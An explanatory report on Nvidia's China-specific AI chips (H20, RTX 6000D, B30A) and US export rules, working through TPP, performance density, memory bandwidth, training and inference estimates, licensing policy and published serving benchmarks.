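# Nvidia's H20, RTX 6000D and B30A: AI chips built for China under US export rules, and how much computing they allow

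## What the export rules measure and what a chip's numbers allow

The H20, the RTX 6000D and the B30A are artificial intelligence chips that the US company Nvidia designed for customers in China, because US export rules barred it from selling its strongest products there. Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began to require one. It designed the RTX 6000D to stay under the limits in the rules and so need no licence. The B30A belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. President Donald Trump declined to allow its export to China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

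The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Its stated aim is to hold back China's military modernisation. Most of its limits apply to figures on a chip's datasheet, which can also be used to calculate how large a model a buyer can train and how fast the trained model can answer. The usual point of comparison is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022 and cannot ship to China without a licence.

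### Computing power, memory and links between chips

Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do each second. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, which a chip does faster when each number uses fewer bits. At 16 bits, long the standard format for training, the H100 does 989.5 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the multiplications in networks pruned to a fixed pattern of zeros. NVIDIA (2024) explains in a datasheet footnote that speeds without sparsity are half those listed, and a reference table by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists 989.4 trillion. The export rules use this lower value, called the dense figure.

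A chip's memory size determines which models fit on it. The H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB). A parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts, takes one byte when stored at 8 bits, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 GB and just fits on a single H100. At 16 bits, the same model takes 140 GB and needs two H100s.

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads and writes its memory. The H100's is 3,350 GB per second. Nvidia reaches this speed with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. GDDR7, the memory on current graphics cards, is cheaper and slower.

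Interconnect bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and the rest of the system. The H100 has 900 GB per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own link between chips, and 128 GB per second over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. Both figures combine traffic in the two directions.

How much each of these matters depends on whether the chip is used for training, which sets a model's parameters, or inference, which runs the finished model. Processing one token (a word or a piece of one) takes roughly two operations per parameter in inference and six in training. During training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory for many operations. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so training speed is limited by computing power.

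Inference has two stages, each limited by a different part of the chip. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and it has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. When the 70-billion-parameter model runs on an H100 with 8-bit parameters and 16-bit arithmetic, a 2,000-token prompt needs 280 trillion operations. These take about 0.28 seconds at full speed, while reading the parameters once takes 0.02 seconds, so computing power limits prefill. In decode, each token needs only 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic but 21 milliseconds to read the parameters. The arithmetic units are idle about 99% of that time, so a chip with a fraction of the computing power would generate tokens for a single user just as quickly.

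McGuire similarly distinguishes training, which requires both high computing power and high memory bandwidth, from inference, for which bandwidth is often more important. The H20 is the standard example of a chip better suited to inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in April 2025 that the H20 was not particularly fast at training but ran inference 20% faster than the H100, a figure it took from a November 2023 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It also argued that the distinction matters less than it used to for anyone trying to slow a rival's progress. Developers now use inference to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. A chip that is good only at inference is therefore still useful for building new models.

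### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS turned computing power into a legal measure with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The measure is total processing performance, or TPP, and the definition reads the same in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

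TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the score is the datasheet's dense figure times the number of bits. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. The H100's dense figure at 16 bits is 989.5 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its score is the same. In an example from BIS, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800, the main threshold of the 2023 rule.

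Where a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. This makes little difference as long as halving the bits doubles the speed, but designers can give a chip enough 4-bit circuitry to more than double it. Suppose Nvidia added a 4-bit mode to the H100 that ran three times as fast as its 8-bit mode. It would do 5,937 trillion operations per second, and the chip's TPP would be 5,937 × 4, or about 23,700, which is 50% higher than before. A 16-bit training run would take just as long, because the 16-bit circuits would be unchanged. The extra speed would help only with work that tolerates 4-bit numbers, which is mostly inference.

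TPP can also flatter a chip. According to NVIDIA (2022), going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the H100's throughput and halves the storage a model needs. A rival chip with the same 16-bit speed and no 8-bit mode would have the same TPP and get none of that benefit. McGuire makes this point about the Chinese company Huawei, whose best chips at the end of 2025 had no native support for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. Nor does TPP register how well a chip performs in use. McGuire puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 80% of the TPP of Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with better memory, but at only 60% of its performance, going by an assessment from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. (The Institute for Progress describes the 60% as a figure for inference, so it may not carry over to training.)

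Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", the area in square millimetres of all the chip's logic dies that use modern, non-planar transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Limiting density as well as TPP stops chipmakers from avoiding the rule by splitting a design into smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 line, and a buyer could order four times as many. But each would still have a density of 19.4, far above the 5.92 at which the 2023 rule also covers smaller chips. A designer can lower the density by keeping a large die and switching part of it off, since BIS counts the whole die. Manufacturers also do this for ordinary reasons, and the main version of the H100 uses 132 of the 144 processor blocks on its die.

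Neither measure accounts for memory, which turned out to be the largest gap in the 2023 rules. BIS later restricted exports of HBM sold separately, but not HBM packaged with a processor. In its April 2025 paper, the Institute for Progress proposed closing the gap by either restricting data-centre chips that carry HBM or adding memory bandwidth to the control parameters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the published criteria for reviewing licences. It sets a limit of 6,500 GB per second on "total DRAM bandwidth", alongside a TPP limit of 21,000. The bandwidth total covers every memory chip the processor reads from, including HBM and graphics memory, so a designer can't avoid the limit by mixing the two. The rule also defines interconnect bandwidth as the two-way transfer rate over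 all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to other chips in the same package. The H100's would be about 1,028 GB per second. The bureau asks applicants to report this figure but sets no limit on it.

### Two standard calculations

The H100's specifications can be turned into two estimates, one for training and one for inference, that work for any other chip as well.

For training, the estimate is the number of chips that a developer needs to finish a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 24 trillion tokens. No cluster runs at its theoretical peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 40% of it:

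chips = 10^25 ÷ (7,776,000 seconds × 989.5 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4) ≈ 3,250

The number of chips needed is proportional to the size of the training run, so a run of 10^26 operations needs 32,500 H100s. With chips that have half the H100's 16-bit speed, a run of either size needs twice as many. According to McGuire, the largest training runs have grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate they become ten times larger in about 19 months.

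DeepSeek's V3 model provides a rough check on the formula. DeepSeek reported training it in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same computing power. The Institute for Progress gives 3.5 × 10^24 operations for Hunyuan-Large, a model by the Chinese company Tencent, and describes V3 as about the same size. With that operation count, the formula gives 50 days for V3. The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, but the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

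The calculation's main omission is networking. The 40% is an assumption about a well-connected cluster, and a chip with slow links may not reach it. Slow links are a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models need fewer operations for their size, but they add network traffic because the chips have to pass tokens back and forth between parts of the model. Training at 8 bits could at best halve the number of H100s needed. The estimate covers only one successful run, not the failed attempts and smaller experiments before it.

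For inference, the estimate is the highest speed at which a chip can write an answer for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Each token requires one pass through 70 GB of parameters, so the limit is the memory bandwidth divided by 70 GB:

3,350 GB per second ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

The formula does not include computing power, which starts to matter when the chip serves many users at once, as commercial services do. With this approach, called batching, one pass through the parameters yields a token for every user in the batch. Thirty-two users could each get up to 48 tokens per second, or about 1,500 in total, from the same memory traffic as a single user. On an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, computing power would become the limit at around 150 users.

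Memory size usually becomes the limit sooner. The chip must store a record of each conversation, which for a model like Meta's Llama 2 70B takes about a third of a megabyte per token. The 10 GB left over on an H100 can hold records for about 30,000 tokens, enough for seven conversations of the model's maximum length. Reading these records also takes bandwidth, so the real speed is somewhat below 48 tokens per second even for one user.

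For a mixture-of-experts model, the divisor is the size of only the parameters used per token. If the model has 700 billion parameters and uses 35 billion per token, the hardware reads 35 GB per token instead of 70. But all 700 GB must fit in memory, which takes at least nine H100s, so the speed also depends on the links between them.

### Why a limit on one chip does not limit a cluster

TPP and performance density describe a single chip, but developers train large models on many chips. Their capacity depends on total computing power, which McGuire calculates as the performance of each chip times the number of chips. This total is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by dense 16-bit speed, so a thousand chips with a quarter of the H100's speed make 250 H100-equivalents. A limit on each chip's performance therefore sets a firm compute ceiling, the largest workload a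 buyer can complete in a given time, only if something also limits how many chips the buyer gets.

Using more, slower chips raises the buyer's costs. With chips a quarter as fast as the H100, the standard training run takes 13,000 of them instead of 3,250. If each draws 700 watts, as an H100 does, the chips alone need 9.1 megawatts instead of 2.3. The buyer also has four times as many servers to buy and connect, and each chip spends more time waiting for others. If this lowers utilisation from 40% to 30%, the run needs about 17,300 chips. Fast interconnect reduces the waiting, so a chip that has it can be worth more to a developer than its TPP suggests, even if it has little computing power.

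Decode can also gain from more chips. If eight H100s split the 70 GB, each reads less than 9 GB per token, so in principle one user could get eight times the speed. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer of the model, and much of the gain disappears if the links between them are slow.

Huawei openly follows this strategy with its CloudMatrix 384 system, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips to compete with Nvidia's 72-chip racks. McGuire doubts that it can work for China as a whole, because Huawei cannot make enough chips. Even on generous assumptions, he expects fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable ones from Nvidia. His objection is about Chinese manufacturing, so it does not apply to chips made for Nvidia in Taiwan that Nvidia may legally ship to China. A customer can join as many of those as its budget and Nvidia's supply allow.

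US rules contain one limit on clusters. Exporters may not supply certain chips, including ones that otherwise need no licence, for a "supercomputer" in China, which BIS defines as a system with at least 100 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold and occupy only about 15,300 cubic feet. It used the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format; at the chip's full 32-bit speed, the number would be about 4,500. Both numbers are small compared with the roughly 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025. But the restriction depends on what the exporter knows about the customer's plans, which BIS cannot determine from a chip's datasheet.

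### Licence requirements and review policies

Under a licence requirement, an exporter can still ship chips if it first applies to BIS and gets approval. The requirement usually comes from a published list, so anyone can check whether a product is covered. Chips above certain thresholds of TPP and performance density fall under entry 3A090. According to Quartz (Tolomia, 2026), BIS clarified in May 2026 guidance that the requirement also covers companies headquartered in China when they buy chips for use elsewhere, and that it had done so since 2023.

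BIS can also act without publishing a rule. In an is-informed letter, it tells a company that a named product, or a class of products, now needs a licence, and the company must stop shipments until it has one. This is much faster than rulemaking, and competitors and customers may learn of the letter only when the recipient discloses it. The Institute for Progress contrasts it with a "red flag" letter, in which BIS points to suspicious features of a sale and tells the exporter to investigate them. A red flag letter does not itself halt the sale, but the exporter can no longer plead ignorance after receiving one.

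The review policy determines how BIS treats an application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses unless the applicant shows why its case is an exception. The 2023 rule applied this policy to China and a presumption of approval to most other destinations. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh the facts of each application without presuming approval or denial. They may refuse it or approve it with conditions.

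The January 2026 rule moved licence applications for some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exports of these chips, including Nvidia's H200, still required a licence. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

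## October 2022 to early 2025: the H20 and the limit on computing power

### The 2022 rule and the chips with slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China only if it exceeded both a computing-power score of 4,800, which BIS calculated in nearly the same way as TPP, and a data rate of 600 GB per second to and from other chips, not counting memory. BIS reviewed most licence applications for these chips under a presumption of denial. According to Fortune (2023), the US government targeted fast links because they make chips suitable for networking together in data centres and supercomputers.

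Nvidia could meet the rule by slowing a chip's links without reducing how much arithmetic it could do. Its A100, the leading data-centre chip before the H100, exchanged data over NVLink at 600 GB per second. For China, Nvidia introduced the A800, which a Reuters report in The Express Tribune put at 400 GB per second. Lenovo Press lists the A800 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same as the A100. That gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is over the limit, but the chip needed no licence because its links were slower. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach the higher data rate, so a software setting would not have been enough. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

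Nvidia did the same to the H100 in March 2023, creating the H800. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an engineering report from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, lists the H800 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same as the H100, with an NVLink speed of 400 GB per second instead of 900. The H800's score was therefore about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Even with another 128 GB per second over PCIe, its links stayed below 600 GB per second.

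Slower links make training take longer, as Reuters noted, but how much longer depends on how well the developer organises the work. By the standard estimate, a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days needs 3,250 H800s if they reach 40% of their peak, the same number as with H100s. If the slower links cut the H800s to 30% of their peak, the run needs about 4,300, a third more, which makes training more expensive but does not prevent it. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

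### The October 2023 thresholds

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-rate test. In a press release, it cited public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. BIS was more direct in the rule itself, where it wrote that it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In a reply to a commenter in the same document, BIS wrote that it was keeping the data-rate parameter, but the new control paragraphs do not contain one. The Institute for Progress dates the end of H800 exports to 23 October 2023, when the US government told Nvidia to stop immediately. The chip had been on the market for nearly seven months.

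The new test used only TPP and performance density. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, it worked as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
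| Any other combination | | None under entry 3A090 |

The density threshold of 5.92 corresponds to the main threshold, a TPP of 4,800. A chip at both thresholds would have a die of 811 square millimetres, almost exactly the size of the H100's.

The advance notice requirement covered weaker chips that BIS thought a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. The exporter had to notify BIS before the first shipment under a purchase order. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to review the notice. If they objected, the exporter needed a licence to ship.

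The rules were looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Those with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt from the entry, whatever their density, and those at 4,800 or above needed only advance notice. BIS wanted to avoid restricting more consumer chips as they became faster. But the exemption depends on what the manufacturer intends and advertises as well as on the chip's measurements, so two products with the same processor can be treated differently.

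According to TechSpot's *US government warns Nvidia against circumventing China export restriction by redesigning chips*, the update stopped exports of the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Nvidia responded with three new data-centre products, the H20, the L20 and the L2, and was rumoured to be preparing a slower RTX 4090 D. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* quotes her complaining in the same speech that "we just draw the line, and they engineer around the line". For the H20, the next restriction took about a year and a half to arrive.

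### How the H20 fits under the limits

The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give the same score:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The chip has no 4-bit arithmetic that could produce a higher one. A TPP of 2,368 is below 4,800, so the H20 needs no licence on computing power alone. It is also below 2,400, so the advance-notice band that starts there does not apply. That leaves the two rows of the table that begin at 1,600, which depend on density. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100:

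performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

This is under both 3.2 and 5.92, so Nvidia could ship the H20 to China without a licence or advance notice.

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, just under the 150 trillion that a TPP of 2,400 allows. If the die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same computing power would have brought the density to 3.2, and Nvidia would have had to give notice. The company therefore kept the full H100 die and cut its computing power by 85%.

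Nvidia had to reduce only the H20's computing power, because the 2023 test did not cover memory or the links between chips. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. It also has the H100's full NVLink speed, more than twice that of the H800, whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the earlier rule.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | 148 | 989.5 | 989.5 |
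| 8-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| NVLink (GB per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Chips for 10^25 operations in 90 days | 21,700 | 3,250 | 3,250 |
| Decode limit for one user, 70-billion-parameter model (tokens per second) | 57 | 48 | 69 |

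The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power, but 20% more memory and 19% more memory bandwidth. The newer H200 equals or beats the H20 on every specification, including memory.

The last two rows come from the standard calculations. For training:

chips = 10^25 ÷ (7,776,000 seconds × 148 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4) ≈ 21,700

The chips alone would cost about $260 million at roughly $12,000 per H20, the average price the Institute for Progress uses. The limit for decode is about 57 tokens per second (4,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB).

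### Why the H20 is good at decode and poor at prefill

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) divides each chip's 8-bit speed by its memory bandwidth, which gives 74 operations per byte for the H20 and about 590 for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of tasks that need fewer operations per byte than the chip's ratio, leaving the arithmetic units partly idle, while computing power limits tasks that need more.

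Decode for a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model needs about two operations per byte read from memory, far fewer than either chip can perform in the time it takes to read that byte. Speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, and the H20 is faster because it has 4,000 GB/s to the H100's 3,350 GB/s. Each additional user adds two more operations per byte, because one pass through the parameters serves everyone. The H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at 37 users and the H100 at about 295. Beyond 37 users, the H20's total output stays at about 2,100 tokens per second while the H100's keeps rising, overtaking the H20 at 44 users.

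A chip can have too little memory to serve that many users. With the 8-bit model loaded, an H20 has 26 GB left for the records of conversations, enough for 19 conversations of 4,096 tokens. An H100 has 10 GB left, enough for seven. In this example the H20 serves each user about as fast as the H100 and produces 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The advantage shrinks when an operator splits the model over several chips, because the parameters then fill less of each chip's memory.

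The H20 is much slower than the H100 at prefill because it has less computing power. The 2,000-token prompt that takes an H100 at least 0.28 seconds takes an H20 at least 1.9 seconds. Liu calculates the time for an 8,192-token prompt on a model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token. Sixteen H20s running at half their peak would need at least 256 milliseconds, compared with about 38 for sixteen H100s. The H20 is slow at training for the same reason.

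Liu also models decode for the same 671-billion-parameter design, with 64 users, 8,192 tokens of context each, and the work split across 16 H20s. For every new token, each chip spends 10.5 milliseconds reading parameters, 9.2 reading conversation records and 3.0 on arithmetic, so the H20's limited computing power barely slows decode in this case. With H100s, the reading would take 23.5 milliseconds instead of 19.7, and the data would fill nearly all of each chip's 80 GB.

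When the chips serve only one user, though, the H20's bandwidth hardly helps either. Reading the parameters needed for a single token takes 0.6 milliseconds, but the 16 chips must also exchange messages 122 times per token, which adds 4.0 milliseconds. The 57 tokens per second in the table is a limit for a model that fits on one chip. For larger models, the delay between chips may matter more than memory bandwidth.

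Liu's figures are mostly calculated from datasheets. In tests on a cluster, Liu got 81% of the H20's listed memory bandwidth and 89% of its listed 8-bit computing power, so actual decode speeds would be somewhat lower than the calculated ones.

### Serving large models on H20s

SemiAnalysis published its estimate that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference about two weeks after the new rule appeared in the Federal Register. The H20's memory bandwidth is also 20% higher. The estimate is sound for decode speed with a few users, but results that companies have published since then show that it does not apply to inference in general.

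Much of that work concerns DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which have 671 billion parameters each. At 8 bits per parameter, either model takes up 671 GB. Eight H20s have 768 GB, so the model fits on one standard server with 97 GB to spare, or about 12 GB per chip. Eight H100s have 640 GB and cannot hold it. In the simplest arrangement, every chip keeps its own copy of the conversation records, which Liu puts at 70 kilobytes per token. The 12 GB on each chip therefore limits the whole server to at most 170,000 tokens, or about 40 conversations of 4,096 tokens each.

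Zhang and colleagues ran R1 this way at Ant Group, though only for prefill. They used one server of eight H20s for each prefill unit and two servers for each decode unit. With 4,096-token prompts, a server processed 16,500 input tokens per second or wrote 5,700 output tokens per second. The decode speed depended on how long each user was willing to wait:

| Ant Group's service level | Maximum time per token | Users per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
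|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 ms | 48 | 714 |
| Pro | 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| Max | 30 ms | 12 | 423 |

Increasing the number of users per chip by 50%, from 32 to 48, raises output by only 6%, so the H20 is close to its limit. Ant's engineers found that it was too slow to meet their response-time targets at 64 or 128 users per chip.

Their experiments with speculative decoding show the same limit. In this technique, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. With one user per chip, predicting further ahead raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 users, it lowered total output from 675 to 554 tokens per second, because there was no idle capacity left and the wrong predictions wasted computing power.

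Two reports on similar DeepSeek models give figures for the faster chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) cites DeepSeek's own results on H800s, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s. LMSYS used SGLang, the same open-source serving software that Ant used.

| | Input tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
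|---|---|---|
| H20 (Ant Group, 4,096-token prompts) | 2,060 | 714 |
| H800 (DeepSeek, without cached prompts) | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H100 (LMSYS, 2,000-token prompts) | 6,540 | 2,790 |

At decode, where the H20 is supposed to be strongest, the H800 produced 2.6 times as much per chip and the H100 3.9 times as much. The comparison is rough because the H100 test used prompts half as long, which makes both stages easier, and DeepSeek's figures are averages from its live service. But differences in setup are unlikely to explain all of a gap that large. Large services handle so many users at once that computing power also limits decode. Liu estimates that, with 8,192 tokens of context, arithmetic starts to take longer than reading parameters at roughly 225 users on 16 H20s. Ant's cheapest service level had 768 users on the same number of chips.

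The H20 performed better in prefill than its specifications suggest. It has 15% of the H100's computing power but handled 32% as many input tokens. Assuming two operations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, Ant's H20s reached about 52% of their 8-bit peak, compared with 24% for LMSYS's H100s and 15% for DeepSeek's H800s. A slow processor with full-speed memory and links spends less of its time waiting for data, so comparing chips by TPP overstates the difference in output.

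ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, paired the H20 with Nvidia's L40S, which has slower memory but cheaper computing power. In its *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) system, H20s handle attention, the part of the model that reads the conversation records, while L40S cards run the experts, the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that process each token. For the same money, this gave up to 1.86 times the decode output of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software, running on H20s alone, and up to 3.24 times that of the open-source program vLLM. Some of the gain came from better software, since ByteDance's system also beat both programs when all three ran on a single type of chip.

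By August 2026, Ant was serving a much larger model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on H20s. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how Ant's engineers used the original 96 GB H20 for prefill and a 141 GB version for decode. They stored the model's experts as 4-bit numbers to save memory but did the arithmetic at 8 bits, because the H20 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers directly.

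For a single user, one server with eight of the 141 GB H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second. The best published figure for the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, was 383.7, or 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak computing power, comparing the B300's 4-bit arithmetic with the H20's 8-bit. But it has only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth, and single-user generation speed depends mainly on bandwidth. Speculative decoding mattered even more than in 2025. On a two-server setup, it raised the single-user speed from 38 tokens per second to between 150 and 174.

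Speed for one user is a poor guide to the cost of a commercial service, however. With 16 users per chip and 4,096-token prompts, each H20 generated 584 tokens per second, and each user received a token about every 27 milliseconds. That total is higher than the R1 figure at a similar speed a year earlier, even though the newer model has over twice as many parameters, but the chips in the newer test had more memory and the model's design was different. LMSYS gives no matching B300 figure for many users, the case in which the B300's computing power would matter most. Long prompts remained slow. Four servers, with 32 H20s in total, took 43.7 seconds to begin answering a prompt of one million tokens.

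### Training on H20s

There is much less evidence about training. The Institute for Progress found a reference to H20s in Tencent's public code for its Hunyuan-Large model, but the accompanying instructions covered only fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model that has already been trained. Tencent has not disclosed how long the main training run took or how many chips it used.

The institute calculated that the run of 3.5 × 10^24 operations would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s, which it estimated was about the largest cluster allowed under BIS's supercomputer restriction. It thought the true figure would be much closer to nine. The standard formula gives a little over eight months. Finishing in two months would have taken about 11,400 chips. The institute inferred from this that Tencent probably had a larger cluster than the rules allowed, but this assumes the model was trained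 on H20s.

The estimate of 21,700 chips for the standard run may be somewhat high. It assumes that H20s and H100s both reach 40% of their peak, whereas Ant's prefill results suggest that H20s can get closer to theirs. At 60%, the run would need 14,500 H20s, still 4.5 times the number of H100s. At 90%, the most optimistic value in the institute's range, it would need about 9,700. But a cluster this size also depends on the network between servers, and Ant's H20 servers had half as many network connections as the H800 servers it compared them with. A developer would also have to house and maintain several times as many machines.

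So H20s can train a large model, but doing so costs more and takes longer than with faster chips. The H20's speed matters most to a company that wants to finish a training run before a competitor. A company with enough electricity can make up for the limit by buying more H20s, at least until it wants a run ten times larger, which would need more than 200,000 of them.

### Reasoning models and the case for restricting the H20

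The Institute for Progress argued in April 2025, shortly before Nvidia disclosed that the H20 now needed a licence, that the 2023 rule had restricted the wrong thing. When BIS chose its thresholds, the main way to improve a model was to train it on more text, which requires computing power. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 changed this. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they do better when given more computing power for each question. Better results therefore require more decode, and Nvidia had barely reduced the H20's performance at that task.

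The institute's other point, that developers now need inference to build new models, applies above all to reinforcement learning. The model first uses inference to generate many attempts, and training in the older sense starts only when its parameters are adjusted afterwards. The paper cited analysts who expected inference to use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026. It also cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who estimated in February 2024 that inference made up 40% of the use of the company's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier.

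Chinese companies also could not easily have bought an equivalent chip from a domestic supplier. The institute rated Huawei's Ascend 910C well below the H20 at inference and expected Huawei to have parts for only about a million 910Cs. Although weaker than an H100, the H20 was strong compared with other suppliers' chips on sale in China.

The H20 is still a poor training chip, as the institute conceded. Reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens, and that first training run takes 4.5 to 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s on the assumptions above. A developer without faster chips has to use more H20s or start from a model that another company has released.

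Reinforcement learning is not always ideal work for the H20. Because no user is waiting for the answers, a developer can generate thousands of them in large batches, and the H800 and H100 outperform the H20 on large batches by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. But a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens per attempt, and the growing record of each attempt takes up memory and has to be read again for every new token. This limits the size of the batches and makes speed depend more on memory bandwidth, which favours the H20. In Ant's 2026 tests with one million tokens of context, each chip had room for at most four requests at a time, against at least 32 with short prompts. The H20's value for reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the length of the model's reasoning, which developers had been increasing.

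## April to August 2025: the H20 comes under licence

### Private letters instead of a rule

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The same day, the US broadcaster NPR reported that the Trump administration had backed off restricting the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. On 14 April, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed both notices the next day. Reuters noted in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that it was unclear whether the government would grant any licences.

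In its filing, NVIDIA (2025) wrote that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it imposed the requirement because buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. The requirement also applied to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid it by buying H20s for a data centre in, say, Singapore.

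BIS did not publish the requirement as a rule. It used is-informed letters instead, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement* (2025). *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, says only that BIS appeared to use such letters. Nvidia's rival AMD received a similar notice about its MI308 chip.

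The legal basis for the licence requirement is section 744.23 of the export regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025). Its general prohibition applies only if the exporter knows that a chip is going to a Chinese supercomputer, or is aware of a high probability that it is. But BIS can also send an exporter a letter requiring a licence whenever it sees an "unacceptable risk" of such a use, whatever the exporter knows about the customer.

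Miller & Chevalier thought BIS probably wanted to prevent stockpiling while it worked out a new policy. Plans for the earlier 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory had leaked nearly six months early, and according to the Institute for Progress, Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

The regulation also sets a presumption of denial for licence applications for China, with some exceptions. One exception covers chips listed in entry 3A090 that are not powerful data-centre products. The H20 was too weak to be listed there, so it did not qualify. Under the text of the regulation, BIS would normally have refused a licence for the H20 but considered applications for some faster gaming cards case by case.

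### A second limit, on moving data

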